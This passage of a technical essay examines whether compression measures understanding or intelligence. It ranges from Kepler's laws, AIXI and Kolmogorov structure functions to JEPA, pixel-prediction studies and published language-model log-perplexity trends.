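A compressor may also model its source at an unhelpful level. The Hutter Prize page describes a scenario in which the universe follows simple computable laws from a simple beginning. A program of a few kilobytes could then simulate the universe, find Wikipedia in it and print enwik9. This program would model the process that produced the encyclopedia, but nobody could run it, and its code would not make the meaning of an article easy to use.

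### Kepler and the stenographer

Premise 3 needs an account of understanding that explains why some compressions seem to involve it and others do not. Queloz and Beckmann compare two ways of shortening the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of planetary positions. Kepler reduced them to three laws. A stenographer could rewrite them in shorthand, which would also save space but reveal nothing new about the planets.

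The size of the saving can be a misleading measure of understanding. If each position has six digits and the file uses 8 bits per digit, a position takes 48 bits. Since there are only ten digits, an efficient notation needs log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits for each, or about 20 per position, which saves 28 bits without any astronomy. If Kepler's laws then predict the first five digits correctly, only the last one has to be stored, at 3.3 bits, which saves just under 17 more.

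Queloz and Beckmann reject the claim that compression and understanding are the same thing. On their definition, a system understands a subject if it has a mental model that helps it predict and compress data about the subject. A mental model here is an internal record that preserves how the parts of the subject relate to each other. They call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding. A deeper understanding is more compact, more accurate and applicable to a wider range of data.

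They apply this to the objection that a zip program compresses text without understanding it. They reply that a zip program does detect real patterns, because it exploits repeated strings and unequal frequencies. Other researchers have even turned such a program into a crude generator of new data by using its predictions of what comes next. But the patterns are in the notation, and the program has no model of what the text is about. They call compression "promiscuous", because grasping very different structures can shorten the same data. One should therefore ask what structure a system has grasped, not just whether it compresses.

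The reply is convincing about zip programs, but it makes premise 3 much less useful as a way to rank systems. If two compressors reach the same length through different structures, the length cannot show which one understands the planets. For example, the two networks that draw the same skull produce practically identical pictures from different internal structures.

Queloz and Beckmann also explain why human understanding so often takes the form of a few short laws. People need models that predict well and fit in memory, but they also need to show others that they can be trusted and to teach what they know. Both social needs favour principles that can be stated quickly. These needs don't apply to a neural network trained only to predict, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop "opaque" understanding, which means predicting accurately with a model too complicated to explain. A physicist's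 theory is therefore short partly for social reasons that don't apply to a network's compressed file.

Their formula for a good model minimises

$$L(D\mid M)+\lambda L(M)$$

which is the length of a two-part code for data D with a model M, except that λ sets how much the model's own length counts. They suggest that different subjects call for different values, with λ below 1 where a subject is too complicated for simple laws. On past data this is risky. The Hutter Prize page notes that if model length counts only half, storing the data inside the model becomes the best solution. The stored data then cost half as much as they would in any ordinary code. Queloz and Beckmann avoid the problem in principle by making future data the real target, where a memorised catalogue is no help.

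They add that a short formula is not always economical. Logicians discovered that they can define "and", "or" and "not" from a single symbol, ↑, which means "not both". This shortens the list of symbols, but "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and longer statements soon become unreadable, which makes the notation impractical for reasoning about everyday things.

In their account, Newton's laws are broader than Kepler's because they compress tides, comets and falling objects as well as the paths of planets. On simulated orbits alone, the network that encoded ellipses had lower prediction error than the one that encoded forces. The shortest code for orbits, tides and falling objects together would probably use Newton's laws, which is the best reason to include breadth in premise 4.

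### Prediction without action

A strong compressor may still be unable to do anything. It can give accurate probabilities for the next frame of a video of the photographed room and have no preference about whether the vase on the table survives. In Hutter's theory, prediction is only one part of an intelligent agent. The complete agent, AIXI, combines Solomonoff's predictor with rewards and planning:

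$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\left(r_t+\cdots+r_m\right)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-|q|}$$

Here aₜ is the action at step t, and eₜ is what the agent then perceives, including a reward rₜ. The last sum covers every program q that would turn the agent's actions into those perceptions, and gives shorter programs more weight. AIXI adds up the rewards from now until a final step m, averages over what might happen, and assumes it will choose the best action at every later step. It then takes the first action of the best plan.

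The programs q take actions as inputs, which passive video does not provide. Suppose that in recordings of the room the curtains are closed 90% of the time when the lamp is on, because people close the curtains and switch on the lamp in the evening. A good compressor will use this correlation. But switching on the lamp does not close the curtains, and a system that had learned only the correlation might predict that it would.

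Even correct predictions about actions do not determine what to do. Suppose a robot can carry the vase quickly, taking 10 seconds with a 90% chance that it arrives intact, or slowly, taking 60 seconds with a 99% chance. An intact vase is worth 1. If each second subtracts 0.001, the quick route is worth 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89 and the slow route 0.99 − 0.06 = 0.93, so the robot should go slowly. If each second subtracts 0.01, the values are 0.80 and 0.39, so it should go quickly. The predictions are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the goal.

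AIXI, like Solomonoff's predictor, is uncomputable. Researchers have built a limited approximation of it. Franz says this single system learned Pac-Man, a simple form of poker, noughts and crosses and several mazes without game-specific programming. It predicted from a fixed number of recent symbols, and Franz doubts that the approach can be extended much further.

Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a definition of intelligence in 2007. In words, intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". As a formula, the score of an agent π is

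$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}$$

where μ runs over all computable environments, K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and V is the reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent scores well by doing well in many environments, with the simplest counting most. AIXI does extremely well on this measure, but largely by construction, because it plans with essentially the same weights that the measure uses to score it. The result shows how prediction could serve a general agent. It is not independent evidence that a good compressor of Wikipedia would be one.

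Richens and colleagues' theorem supports the inference in the opposite direction, because it shows that general competence requires a predictive model under their assumptions. The vase example shows that such a model is not sufficient for general competence.

Compressing a varied file well also does not guarantee that a system is general. The mixing programs in Mahoney's table combine the predictions of many small models, some of them specialised for particular kinds of text. With enough specialised models, such a program could compress a varied file well without any general ability to deal with a new subject. Counting the program's size as part of the compressed size discourages this, because shared rules take less space than separate ones, but one gigabyte of text may be too little for the difference to matter.

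Franz would test generality differently, by starting with everything simple instead of one large sample of human knowledge. One runs all programs up to a certain length, within a time limit, and asks the compressor to find the best program for each output. If an output x has a best program of length p*, and the compressor finds one of length p, the score is

$$r=\frac{|x|-p}{|x|-p^{*}}$$

If the shortest program for a 1,000-bit string is 50 bits long, a system that finds a 240-bit program saves 760 of a possible 950 bits and scores 0.8. A system that averaged close to 1 would be general up to that level of complexity, and researchers could then raise the level. But the number of programs doubles with every extra bit, so listing them all is feasible only for very short programs.

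The AI researcher François Chollet offered a rival account in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks are. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because designers can produce it with built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of practice. His ARC puzzles therefore show a system a few examples of one coloured grid changing into another, and the system must apply the rule to a new grid.

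On this account, a short code for past data is at most a product of intelligence. A system could get the code from its designers, just as someone who finds the seed gets the secret. The shortest code may even prepare a system poorly for new tasks, because it omits every detail that did not help with the old ones.

Sequential compression avoids part of this objection. Suppose two untrained networks compress the same text, each using 3 bits per character at first and 1 bit per character once it has learned. If one takes 10 million characters to learn and the other takes 100 million, the slower learner's output is 180 million bits (22.5 megabytes) longer. Scoring by total code length therefore rewards fast learning, and counting the program's size penalises built-in knowledge. The Hutter Prize does both to some extent. But it tests learning on one very long file, which entrants have been able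 to study for years, while Chollet wants to know how a system copes with a task that neither it nor its designers have seen.

### Comparing two systems on the same data

A shorter code does guarantee better decisions when it is close enough to the best possible one. Let P be the true probabilities and Q a system's estimates. The number of bits that the system wastes on average is

$$\varepsilon=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

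Suppose that someone uses Q to choose between actions whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the image. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, choosing with Q instead of P reduces the expected reward by at most

$$\sqrt{2\,\varepsilon\ln 2}$$

If the system wastes 0.0001 bits, the loss is at most 0.012, and if it wastes 0.01 bits, at most 0.12. If it wastes more than about 0.72 bits, the limit exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, and so no longer restricts the loss.

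This formula uses the wasted bits for the whole image because all of them might concern the one question that matters. The generic predictor in the earlier example needed 589,824 bits for the photographed room, but a system would have to come within one bit of the best achievable average to guarantee good answers to every possible question about the room. A system that wastes 4,000 bits predicts the picture better overall than one that wastes 5,000, but it could still be worse at telling whether the cup is full.

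This supports the critic in the 2015 exchange about guarantees. Burfoot's position still holds as a claim about tendencies, and the tendency should be strongest when both systems compress the same broad data, count their models in the same way, have similar time and memory, and have already exploited the easy statistical patterns. Mahoney's table does not meet all these conditions. Bellard's nncp produces a code almost 3% shorter than fx2-cmix does, but it runs on different hardware, and neither program has to answer a question or carry out a task. Its lead proves that it predicts this particular file better, but only a test of other abilities could establish whether it is more capable at anything else.

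## Which bits of an image matter for understanding

A person looking at a photograph usually wants very little of the information in it. A typical contest image, like the photograph of the room, takes up about 1.57 million raw bits. In the 2015 discussion with Burfoot, the critic asked how many yes-or-no questions about such an image a person would normally want answered. The questions would be chosen as in a game of twenty questions, so that together they tell the person as much as possible. Each would have roughly even odds across the whole collection, which makes its answer worth one bit. The critic guessed 10, 100 and 1,000 questions.

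Even 1,000 bits are only 0.06% of the raw file, and they are still a small share after compression. In the illustrative budget for the photographed room, the generic predictor needed 589,824 bits, of which about 403,000 were sensor noise. The other 187,000 or so encoded textures, lighting, lens faults, traces of earlier JPEG compression and the outlines of the furniture. A compressor can save many bits on these and still get the 1,000 interesting bits wrong.

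Burfoot answered that a vision system should not decide in advance what is relevant. A shadow at the edge of a picture doesn't matter to most viewers but may be important to a detective, and even viewers who don't care about shadows use them to work out shapes. This is a good reason to keep the whole photograph, but a weaker reason to rank systems by how few bits they need to store it. Such a ranking gives a bit that encodes carpet texture the same weight as a bit that a robot needs to determine whether a cup is full.

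He also thought an objective score was well worth the tedious detail. His own work on text compression required close attention to capital letters, commas and different kinds of quotation marks. He argued that scientists want to understand reality for its own sake, so people who study vision should find textures, shadows and lens faults interesting. On that view, a good compressor understands photographs, including the camera that took them. That is a legitimate subject, but it is different from understanding the room, which is what a household robot needs to do.

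Another participant described an agent that plays a shooting game like *Quake* and sees only the pixels on the screen. Such games use noise functions, short programs that produce random-looking patterns, to make walls and floors look rough. Compressing the screen as far as possible would require recovering the settings of those functions, which the participant called computationally intractable. A system could waste a lot of effort modeling the noise slightly better, even though a player could switch the textures off and still win.

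The best counter-argument was that important facts also help to predict unimportant pixels. A compressor might use 100 bits to record that a picture contains a face in a certain pose, and save 1,000 bits on the pixels of the skin, eyes and hair. The net saving of 900 bits comes from knowing what faces look like. If a predictor's probabilities were already correct, a fact that takes 100 bits to state would save at most 100 bits on average. Competition therefore rewards knowledge of faces, but 900 bits is a small saving, and a better noise model that saved 0.005 bits per colour value would offset it.

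One participant also quoted Andrej Karpathy, a computer-vision researcher, who had asked what distinguishes a face from a random bush if all one has is pixels, and had answered "nothing". He suspected that people would have to supply labels to make networks pay special attention to the things people care about.

### Code length and the pictures a model draws

Very different behaviour can be worth even fewer bits than the critic's lowest guess. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, give an example that they credit to earlier work by van den Oord and Joni Dambre. Let p be an excellent model of photographs and q a bad one that produces only static. A third model, m, uses p 1% of the time and q the other 99%:

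$$m(x)=0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)$$

Both terms are positive, so m(x) is at least 0.01 p(x). Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 m(x)\le -\log_2 p(x)+\log_2 100$$

The mixture therefore needs at most 6.64 bits more than p to encode an image of any size. For the photographed room, this would add about 0.001% to the generic predictor's code. Yet 99 in 100 new pictures sampled from the mixture will be static.

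Replacing the static with copies of training photographs, altered too slightly for anyone to notice, would give a mixture that produces convincing pictures 99% of the time and has almost the same code length on unseen photographs. Code length is therefore a poor guide to the pictures a model will produce. Good pictures don't guarantee good compression either, because a model that only copied its training photographs would produce beautiful pictures but compress new ones very badly.

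The mixture still does well when it receives a picture instead of inventing one. By Bayes' theorem, the weight it gives to its good part after seeing x is

$$\alpha=\frac{0.01\,p(x)}{0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)}$$

A real photograph is far more probable under p than under q, so α is almost exactly 1. If p needs 3 bits per colour value and static needs 8, each value shifts the odds towards p by about 5 bits. The initial odds favour q by 6.6 bits, so a few values are enough to reverse them. Theis and colleagues point out that the mixture can therefore classify pictures or fill in missing parts nearly as well as p. They recommend testing a model directly on its intended use. Their example is a serious problem for choosing an image generator by code length, but a much smaller one for building a system that interprets camera images.

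Current image generators show a milder version of the same mismatch. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) finds that models with shorter codes often have slightly worse FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. But the paper's own method had both the shortest code and the best FID among models with similar code lengths, so the conflict is not inevitable.

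### Separating a cross from random pixels

The critic relied on intuition to say which bits were meaningful. Several theories try to define meaningful bits, and one small picture shows how they differ. *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, by de Rooij and Vitányi, describes an experiment with a simple black-and-white cross that fills a square of 64 by 64 pixels, in which 377 pixels chosen at random have the wrong colour. The raw picture takes 4,096 bits, and their general-purpose compressor reduced it to 3,179.

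Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate the cross from the errors in 1974. His structure function treats a model as a set of possible pictures. For each limit k on the length of the model's description, it gives the size of the smallest set that still contains the actual picture x:

$$h_x(k)=\min_{S}\{\log_2|S| : x\in S,\; K(S)\le k\}$$

K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists the set S. With almost no bits, the only set that can be described is "all pictures of this size", and picking out one member takes 4,096 bits. About 270 bits are enough to describe the cross and the number of errors. The set then contains every picture that differs from the cross in exactly 377 pixels, and picking one out takes about 1,810 bits. After that, each extra bit of description can only halve the set, for example by giving the location of an error. The curve therefore drops steeply until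 about 270 bits, then falls by one bit for each bit added to the description.

The bend marks the boundary between structure and noise. The simplest model at the bend is called the minimal sufficient statistic, which in this theory means the shortest description that leaves only random detail unexplained. The full two-part code is about 2,080 bits long, shorter than the compressor's 3,179, because the compressor did not separate the cross from the errors.

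Nobody can compute the structure function exactly, so the experiment replaced K with compressed size and searched through many candidate pictures. The picture with the shortest two-part code was a cross that took 260 bits and differed from the original in three pixels. A simple rule that flipped any pixel if most of its neighbours disagreed left 40 errors, nearly all along the edges, because it could not represent a long straight line.

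In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi call the two kinds of information "meaningful" and "accidental". For a series of astronomical observations, the meaningful part would be the laws of gravity and the accidental part would be the starting values. They prove that the shortest two-part code always selects a model that fits the data as well as any other model of the same complexity. They also prove that the curve can have almost any shape that the basic limits allow, so some data have no clear bend.

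Information can be "meaningful" in this sense without being useful. De Rooij and Vitányi found hardly any noise in a small grey picture of a mouse, yet they could discard more than half of its 7,995 bits before its quality suffered noticeably. The weave of the rug in the photographed room would also count as structure, whether or not anyone cares about it.

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000, requires someone to say what matters. Let X be the picture, Y the thing one wants to know, and Z the record that a system keeps. The best record minimises

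$$I(X;Z)-\beta\, I(Y;Z)$$

I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits one quantity reveals about another. The first term measures how much of the picture the record keeps, and the second measures how much the record reveals about the answer. A larger β puts more weight on the answer. In effect, this turns Soatto and Chiuso's task-relative sufficiency into a trade-off.

Suppose that the picture could show a cross, a square, a ring or a triangle, with equal probability, and that 377 wrong pixels never make one shape look like another. The task is to name the shape. With β = 2, the possible records score as follows, and the lowest score is best:

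| Record | Bits kept about the picture | Bits about the shape | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Name of the shape | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Whole picture | about 1,812 | 2 | about 1,808 |

The name is easily the best record for this question, although it is far too short to redraw the cross from. For a different question, such as whether the top row contained an even number of errors, the best record would keep that one bit of noise and drop the cross. The critic's 10 to 1,000 bits reflect the same idea, but for a long list of questions instead of one.

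Both theories assume an observer with unlimited time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define structure for an observer whose programs must finish within a time limit T. Among all such programs P that assign probabilities to the data X, the best one minimises the expected two-part code:

$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P}\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

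The length of this program, |P*|, is the epiplexity, which measures the structure that the observer can extract. The remaining term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the part that looks random to the observer. For a thousand pictures of the same cross with new errors in each, the best program contains the cross and the error rate. The epiplexity is a few hundred bits, while encoding the errors takes about 1.8 million bits.

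The time limit matters if a pseudorandom generator with a secret 256-bit seed chooses which pixels are wrong. The structure function, which allows unlimited computing time, would count the generator's program as structure and only the seed's 256 bits as accidental. An observer who cannot search through all the seeds has to treat the errors as noise. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure generator has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

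This partly answers the objection about game textures. If no practical compressor can invert the noise functions, the textures add about the same number of bits to every competitor's score. (Game designers rarely use secure generators, so the theorem may not cover their textures.) But a texture's typical colour and roughness are easy to learn, and they count as structure even if they don't affect the game.

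An observer with limited time may also need to represent objects. In Conway's Game of Life, a simple rule turns the squares of a grid on and off, and small patterns called gliders travel across it. An observer with enough time can run the rule and ignore the gliders. One with less time predicts better by learning what gliders are, how fast they move and what happens when they collide, which takes a longer program. Finzi and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained transformers on a one-dimensional system of the same kind, though they have not proved it for the Game of Life itself. The networks extracted more structure as computation increased, up to a point. Beyond that point, a network that worked through the intermediate steps did better with a much shorter description. Systems that cannot simulate every particle in a room may likewise benefit from representing it as sofas and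 lamps.

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from how a network's loss falls during training. They compared equal amounts of web text, chess games and small pictures, and found the most epiplexity in the text and the least in the pictures. More than 99% of the information in the pictures was random to the networks, which supports the critic's suspicion about what the bits encode.

Their chess experiment shows that a network can learn more from data that takes a longer code. They trained networks on games written either as the moves followed by the final board or as the board followed by the moves. The second order was harder to predict because the network had to work backwards from the board to the moves. It also had higher epiplexity, and networks trained on it were much better at judging which player was ahead and equally good at chess puzzles. They stress that epiplexity measures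 the amount of structure, whether or not that structure is relevant to a given task, so higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task.

### Predicting pixels or features

Engineers face the same choice when they train a vision network without labels. They can hide part of a picture and ask the network for the missing pixels, or ask only for a description of the missing part. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, takes the second approach. One network, the encoder f, turns the visible part x into a latent representation, and a predictor g uses it to guess the latent representation of the hidden part y. The two kinds of training minimise different errors:

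$$\text{pixels: } \|g(f(x))-y\|^2 \qquad\qquad \text{JEPA: } \|g(f(x))-\bar f(y)\|^2$$

Here f̄ is the encoder for the hidden part, usually a slowly updated copy of f. Suppose the hidden part is the right half of the noisy cross. A pixel predictor cannot predict which pixels are wrong, so its error stays above zero even if it predicts the shape perfectly. In a JEPA, f̄ can leave the wrong pixels out of its description, so the predictor can match that description exactly.

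With this freedom, an encoder could make prediction perfect by giving every picture the same description, so JEPA training needs some way to prevent such a collapse. It also lacks the objective score that Burfoot wanted. Each network produces its own prediction targets, so a lower error does not show that one network predicts the world better than another. The method removes only detail that is hard to predict. A JEPA may still learn the weave of a rug, because each patch is easy to predict from the one next to it.

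Prediction is also difficult when the hidden part could be several different things. If half of similar sofas have a loose cushion, a predictor that gives a single answer will tend towards an average of the descriptions with and without the cushion. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) replaces the single answer with a random variable that can represent the alternatives. The paper presents this as fulfilling the intent of Yann LeCun's original JEPA design.

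In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) split small photographs into components and ranked them by their share of the variation between pixels. A classifier that saw only the top components, which held 90% of the variation, got 45% of test images right, while one that saw only the bottom components, which held 20%, got 55% right. A network trained to reconstruct pictures learns the top components first, so it can produce good-looking copies long before it learns what helps to recognise objects.

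They also trained pairs of networks that reconstructed pictures equally well, but gave one network in each pair an extra training signal from labels. Networks with the same reconstruction error ranged from 50% to almost 90% accuracy at recognising ten kinds of object. The mismatch between reconstruction and recognition was largest for detailed pictures with cluttered backgrounds and much smaller for pictures without backgrounds.

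These results are stronger evidence against squared error than against lossless coding. Suppose a network halves its typical error on a strong component from 100 brightness levels to 50, and on a weak one from 4 to 2. The squared error falls by 7,500 in the first case and by only 12 in the second. In a lossless code, each improvement saves about one bit per value. Weak but informative components therefore count for much more in code length than in squared error, although an object's outline still counts no more than an equally predictable pattern on the wall.

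Changing the task can also help. Balestriero and LeCun proved that, for linear networks, hiding patches of the input can make the learned features more useful, while adding ordinary random noise does not affect their usefulness. The best patch size depended on the images.

An older experiment suggests that networks do learn useful information about images if they predict pixels well enough. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict pictures of 32 by 32 pixels one colour value at a time, then trained the same networks further to name the objects in labelled photographs. Classification error kept falling steadily as networks got larger, even at sizes where the pixel loss had almost reached its estimated floor. Networks of the same sizes trained only on the labels overfitted. Henighan and colleagues concluded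 that a lot of meaning lies in the "last few bits".

This supports Burfoot's view that understanding eventually helps compression, but the figures also support the critic. The estimated floor was 6,806 nats per picture, or about 9,800 bits. In a separate test, a typical caption and its picture shared only about 8 nats, or 11.5 bits, equivalent to two or three words by the paper's estimate. That figure would rise with better models, and many of the captions had little to do with their pictures. Still, it is close to the critic's lowest guess. A difference of a few bits near the floor can rank networks of the same design, but when two designs differ by a few hundred bits in how they handle texture, that gap could easily hide it.

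Captions also miss things that matter. Fu (2025), in *An Transmission Theory for Vision-Language Models*, uses "describable information" to mean the part of a picture that words can convey. He compares a vision-language model to a witness describing a suspect to a police artist, who can draw the essential features but not every detail. Fu argues that this limit depends on the language rather than the witness's ability. A robot reaching for a cup may need the exact angle of the handle, which a caption would rarely give.

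*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025), from Meta and the University of Hong Kong, returns to pixel prediction. It introduces Pixio, a network that learned from 2 billion web pictures by filling in hidden pixels. Pixio matched or outperformed DINOv3, a leading network that learns by comparing and predicting latent features, when trained at similar scale. The tests included estimating depth, reconstructing 3D scenes, outlining objects and controlling robots. Pixio had a harder fill-in task and a better architecture than earlier systems of its kind, so the 2024 results do not show a permanent limit on what a network can learn by predicting pixels.

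Other researchers still use both approaches and combine them. *DIME* (2026) develops a form of pixel prediction for faces. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* notes that some methods now add pixel reconstruction to latent training because it helps with tasks that need an answer for every part of the picture. It also says that pixel methods usually learn less abstract features.

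### Language-model training as lossy compression

A network trained on lossless code length can still discard some of the information in an image. If it reads the noisy cross row by row, it has to keep the shape so far and the error rate, but it can discard the positions of earlier errors because they do not help predict the next row. The compressed file still encodes those errors, using about 0.44 bits per pixel, so the image can be recovered exactly even though the network does not retain all of it.

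*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Princeton University and the AI company Cohere, describes the training of language models in this way. In a companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin compares a language model to an MP3 file, which leaves out sounds that people can't hear. He argues that forgetting helps a model generalise because it brings together things that differ only in unimportant details. He says lossless formats, by contrast, memorise like a lookup table. That is a fair description of the stored file, but the predictor that produced the file can generalise as well as any other.

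The study applies the information bottleneck, with the preceding text as X, the following text as Y and the network's internal activity as Z. The theory predicts that a network first learns more about Y and then compresses, discarding information about X that it does not need. OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, followed this pattern, and the compression phase took up most of its training. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase but then drifted slowly away from the best trade-off. Earlier researchers found that some simple networks generalise without a compression phase, so the pattern may not be necessary for learning.

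Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 open models on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. They divided the information each model kept about the following text by the information it kept about the preceding text. This ratio correlated with the test results at 0.52. The amount kept about the following text had almost no correlation with the results by itself, so the better models carried less unnecessary information. The estimates are rough, because most cover only single tokens and none covers more than four in a row.

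A different measure predicted the results better. The researchers measured how much a model's internal activity revealed about which of two answers to the same question people had preferred and which they had rejected. This measure had a correlation of 0.76 with the test results and also predicted how well models followed instructions, which the ratio did not. How efficiently a model compresses text was therefore less informative than whether it had kept a particular kind of information that people care about.

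## Measured links between compression and capability

To test whether better compression goes with greater ability, researchers need to measure each of many systems' code length on unseen data and its score on some other task. They have plenty of these paired measurements for text and some for computer code, but far fewer for images.

### Language models on text

The usual starting point is *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), by Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They connected Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to an arithmetic coder, so that its predictions set the code lengths. They then cut photographs into greyscale patches of 32 by 64 pixels and passed each brightness value to the model as a text character. Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, but it compressed the patches to less than half their raw size, while PNG, a format designed for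 images, compressed them to 58.5%.

Chinchilla adapted to each patch as it read the pixels. After a few rows, it could continue a gradient much as it would continue a repetitive list. Much smaller transformers trained on Wikipedia text lacked this ability and roughly doubled the size of the patches.

These results exclude the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while each test collection held one gigabyte. Counting the model, as the Hutter Prize's rules require, would make the compressed pictures about 140 times as large as the originals. Chinchilla would have to compress roughly a terabyte of patches before its savings over PNG equalled the size of its weights. Delétang and colleagues also found that, once they counted parameters, each collection had a best model size, beyond which extra parameters took up more space than they saved.

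The study shows that skill at predicting text can carry over to other data, but it does not compare compression with any other ability. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Yuzhen Huang and colleagues (2024) compared it with benchmark performance. They tested 31 public language models on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, programming and mathematics, and measured how well the models compressed recent text matched to each subject (web pages, Python code and mathematical papers). They measured compression in bits per character, which allows a fair comparison between models that split text into different tokens. The correlation between bits per character and average benchmark score was about −0.95, so a straight line accounts for about 90% of the variation in scores.

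This is probably the best evidence for the compression argument, but it doesn't show that compression causes the ability. Models with more parameters and more training text both compress better and score higher on tests. Many of the 31 models also belong to the same few families, so they amount to fewer than 31 independent observations. The line may look straight partly because it covers a short range, as almost any smooth curve would, and test scores must eventually level off because they cannot exceed 100%.

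The line also describes averages over several tests. The connection is looser on single multiple-choice tests because each step from log-likelihood to final score weakens the connection with scale, as Bradley, Biderman, Koyejo and colleagues (2024) found in a study of five model families on twelve such tests. Suppose one model gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 and the likeliest wrong option 0.25, while another gives them 0.40 and 0.45. The second model needs fewer bits for the correct answer (1.32 against 1.74) but scores zero because it picks the wrong option.

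Conklin and colleagues found that, across 47 open models, the amount of information a network kept about the following text had almost no relation to its test results. This seems to contradict the strong correlation Yuzhen Huang and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Huang and colleagues counted the bits each model needed to encode long passages, while Conklin and colleagues' estimates covered at most four tokens in a row.

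### OpenAI's measurements on its own code

The public models in these studies were well behind the systems that companies now sell. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, gives much more recent figures. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, writes that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, "training a compressor". He means pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of data. The description is literally correct, because any such predictor can drive an arithmetic coder.

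Pachocki proposes log-perplexity as a measure that all developers could publish and use in shared safety standards. He gives figures for OpenAI's base models, which are the networks produced by pretraining. OpenAI tested them all on the same set of internal code, which it had held out of training. Because the code is private, a model is less likely to have memorised it from the internet. But outsiders cannot repeat the test, and a model that predicts one company's code well may not predict other things equally well.

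Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the values below use natural logarithms. Multiplying each by 1.44 converts it to bits. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main values.

| Log-perplexity | Bits per token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 1.43 | GPT-3.5 |
| about 0.91 | 1.31 | GPT-4 |
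| about 0.76 | 1.10 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | 1.01 to 0.98 | Further transformative capabilities, which he expects |

A model at 0.76 needs 23% fewer bits than GPT-3.5 for the same tokens. The range at the bottom of the table includes 0.693, where the code uses exactly one bit per token, but there is no reason in information theory to expect new abilities at that value. Pachocki matched the capabilities to the values after seeing both. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values. Current models also receive a lot of training after the stage that log-perplexity measures, so the mathematical results cannot be credited to compression alone.

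*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted a line with one bend to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's released models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss normally requires a larger increase in computation than the last.

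The size of the acceleration is uncertain because OpenAI's series has only 13 models. According to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR now puts it at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. *Don't Worry About the Vase* mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artefact. The blog doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of code.

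A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could also have distorted the curve. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. Suppose the log-probability loss on a file totals 900 units. A tokenizer that cuts the file into 1,000 tokens gives an average loss of 0.90 per token. A newer one with longer tokens might cut it into 900, which raises the average to 1.00 even though the compressed file is the same size. An uncorrected switch to longer tokens would therefore have flattened the curve around 2024, hiding some progress. It would not by itself explain the steep fall two years later.

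gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers an ordinary explanation for the fall. It says OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and that, once it fixed the problems, two years of research took effect at nearly the same time. Anthropic's curve is consistent with this. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling earlier while OpenAI's was fairly flat. If gw is right, part of the 2026 rate is catching up and will not last.

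### Capability gains from reinforcement learning

*Don't Worry About the Vase* finds little difference in log-perplexity between GPT-4, from early 2023, and GPT-5.2, from almost three years later. OpenAI's products improved greatly over the same period, which makes it a useful test of the compression argument. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. It taught models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

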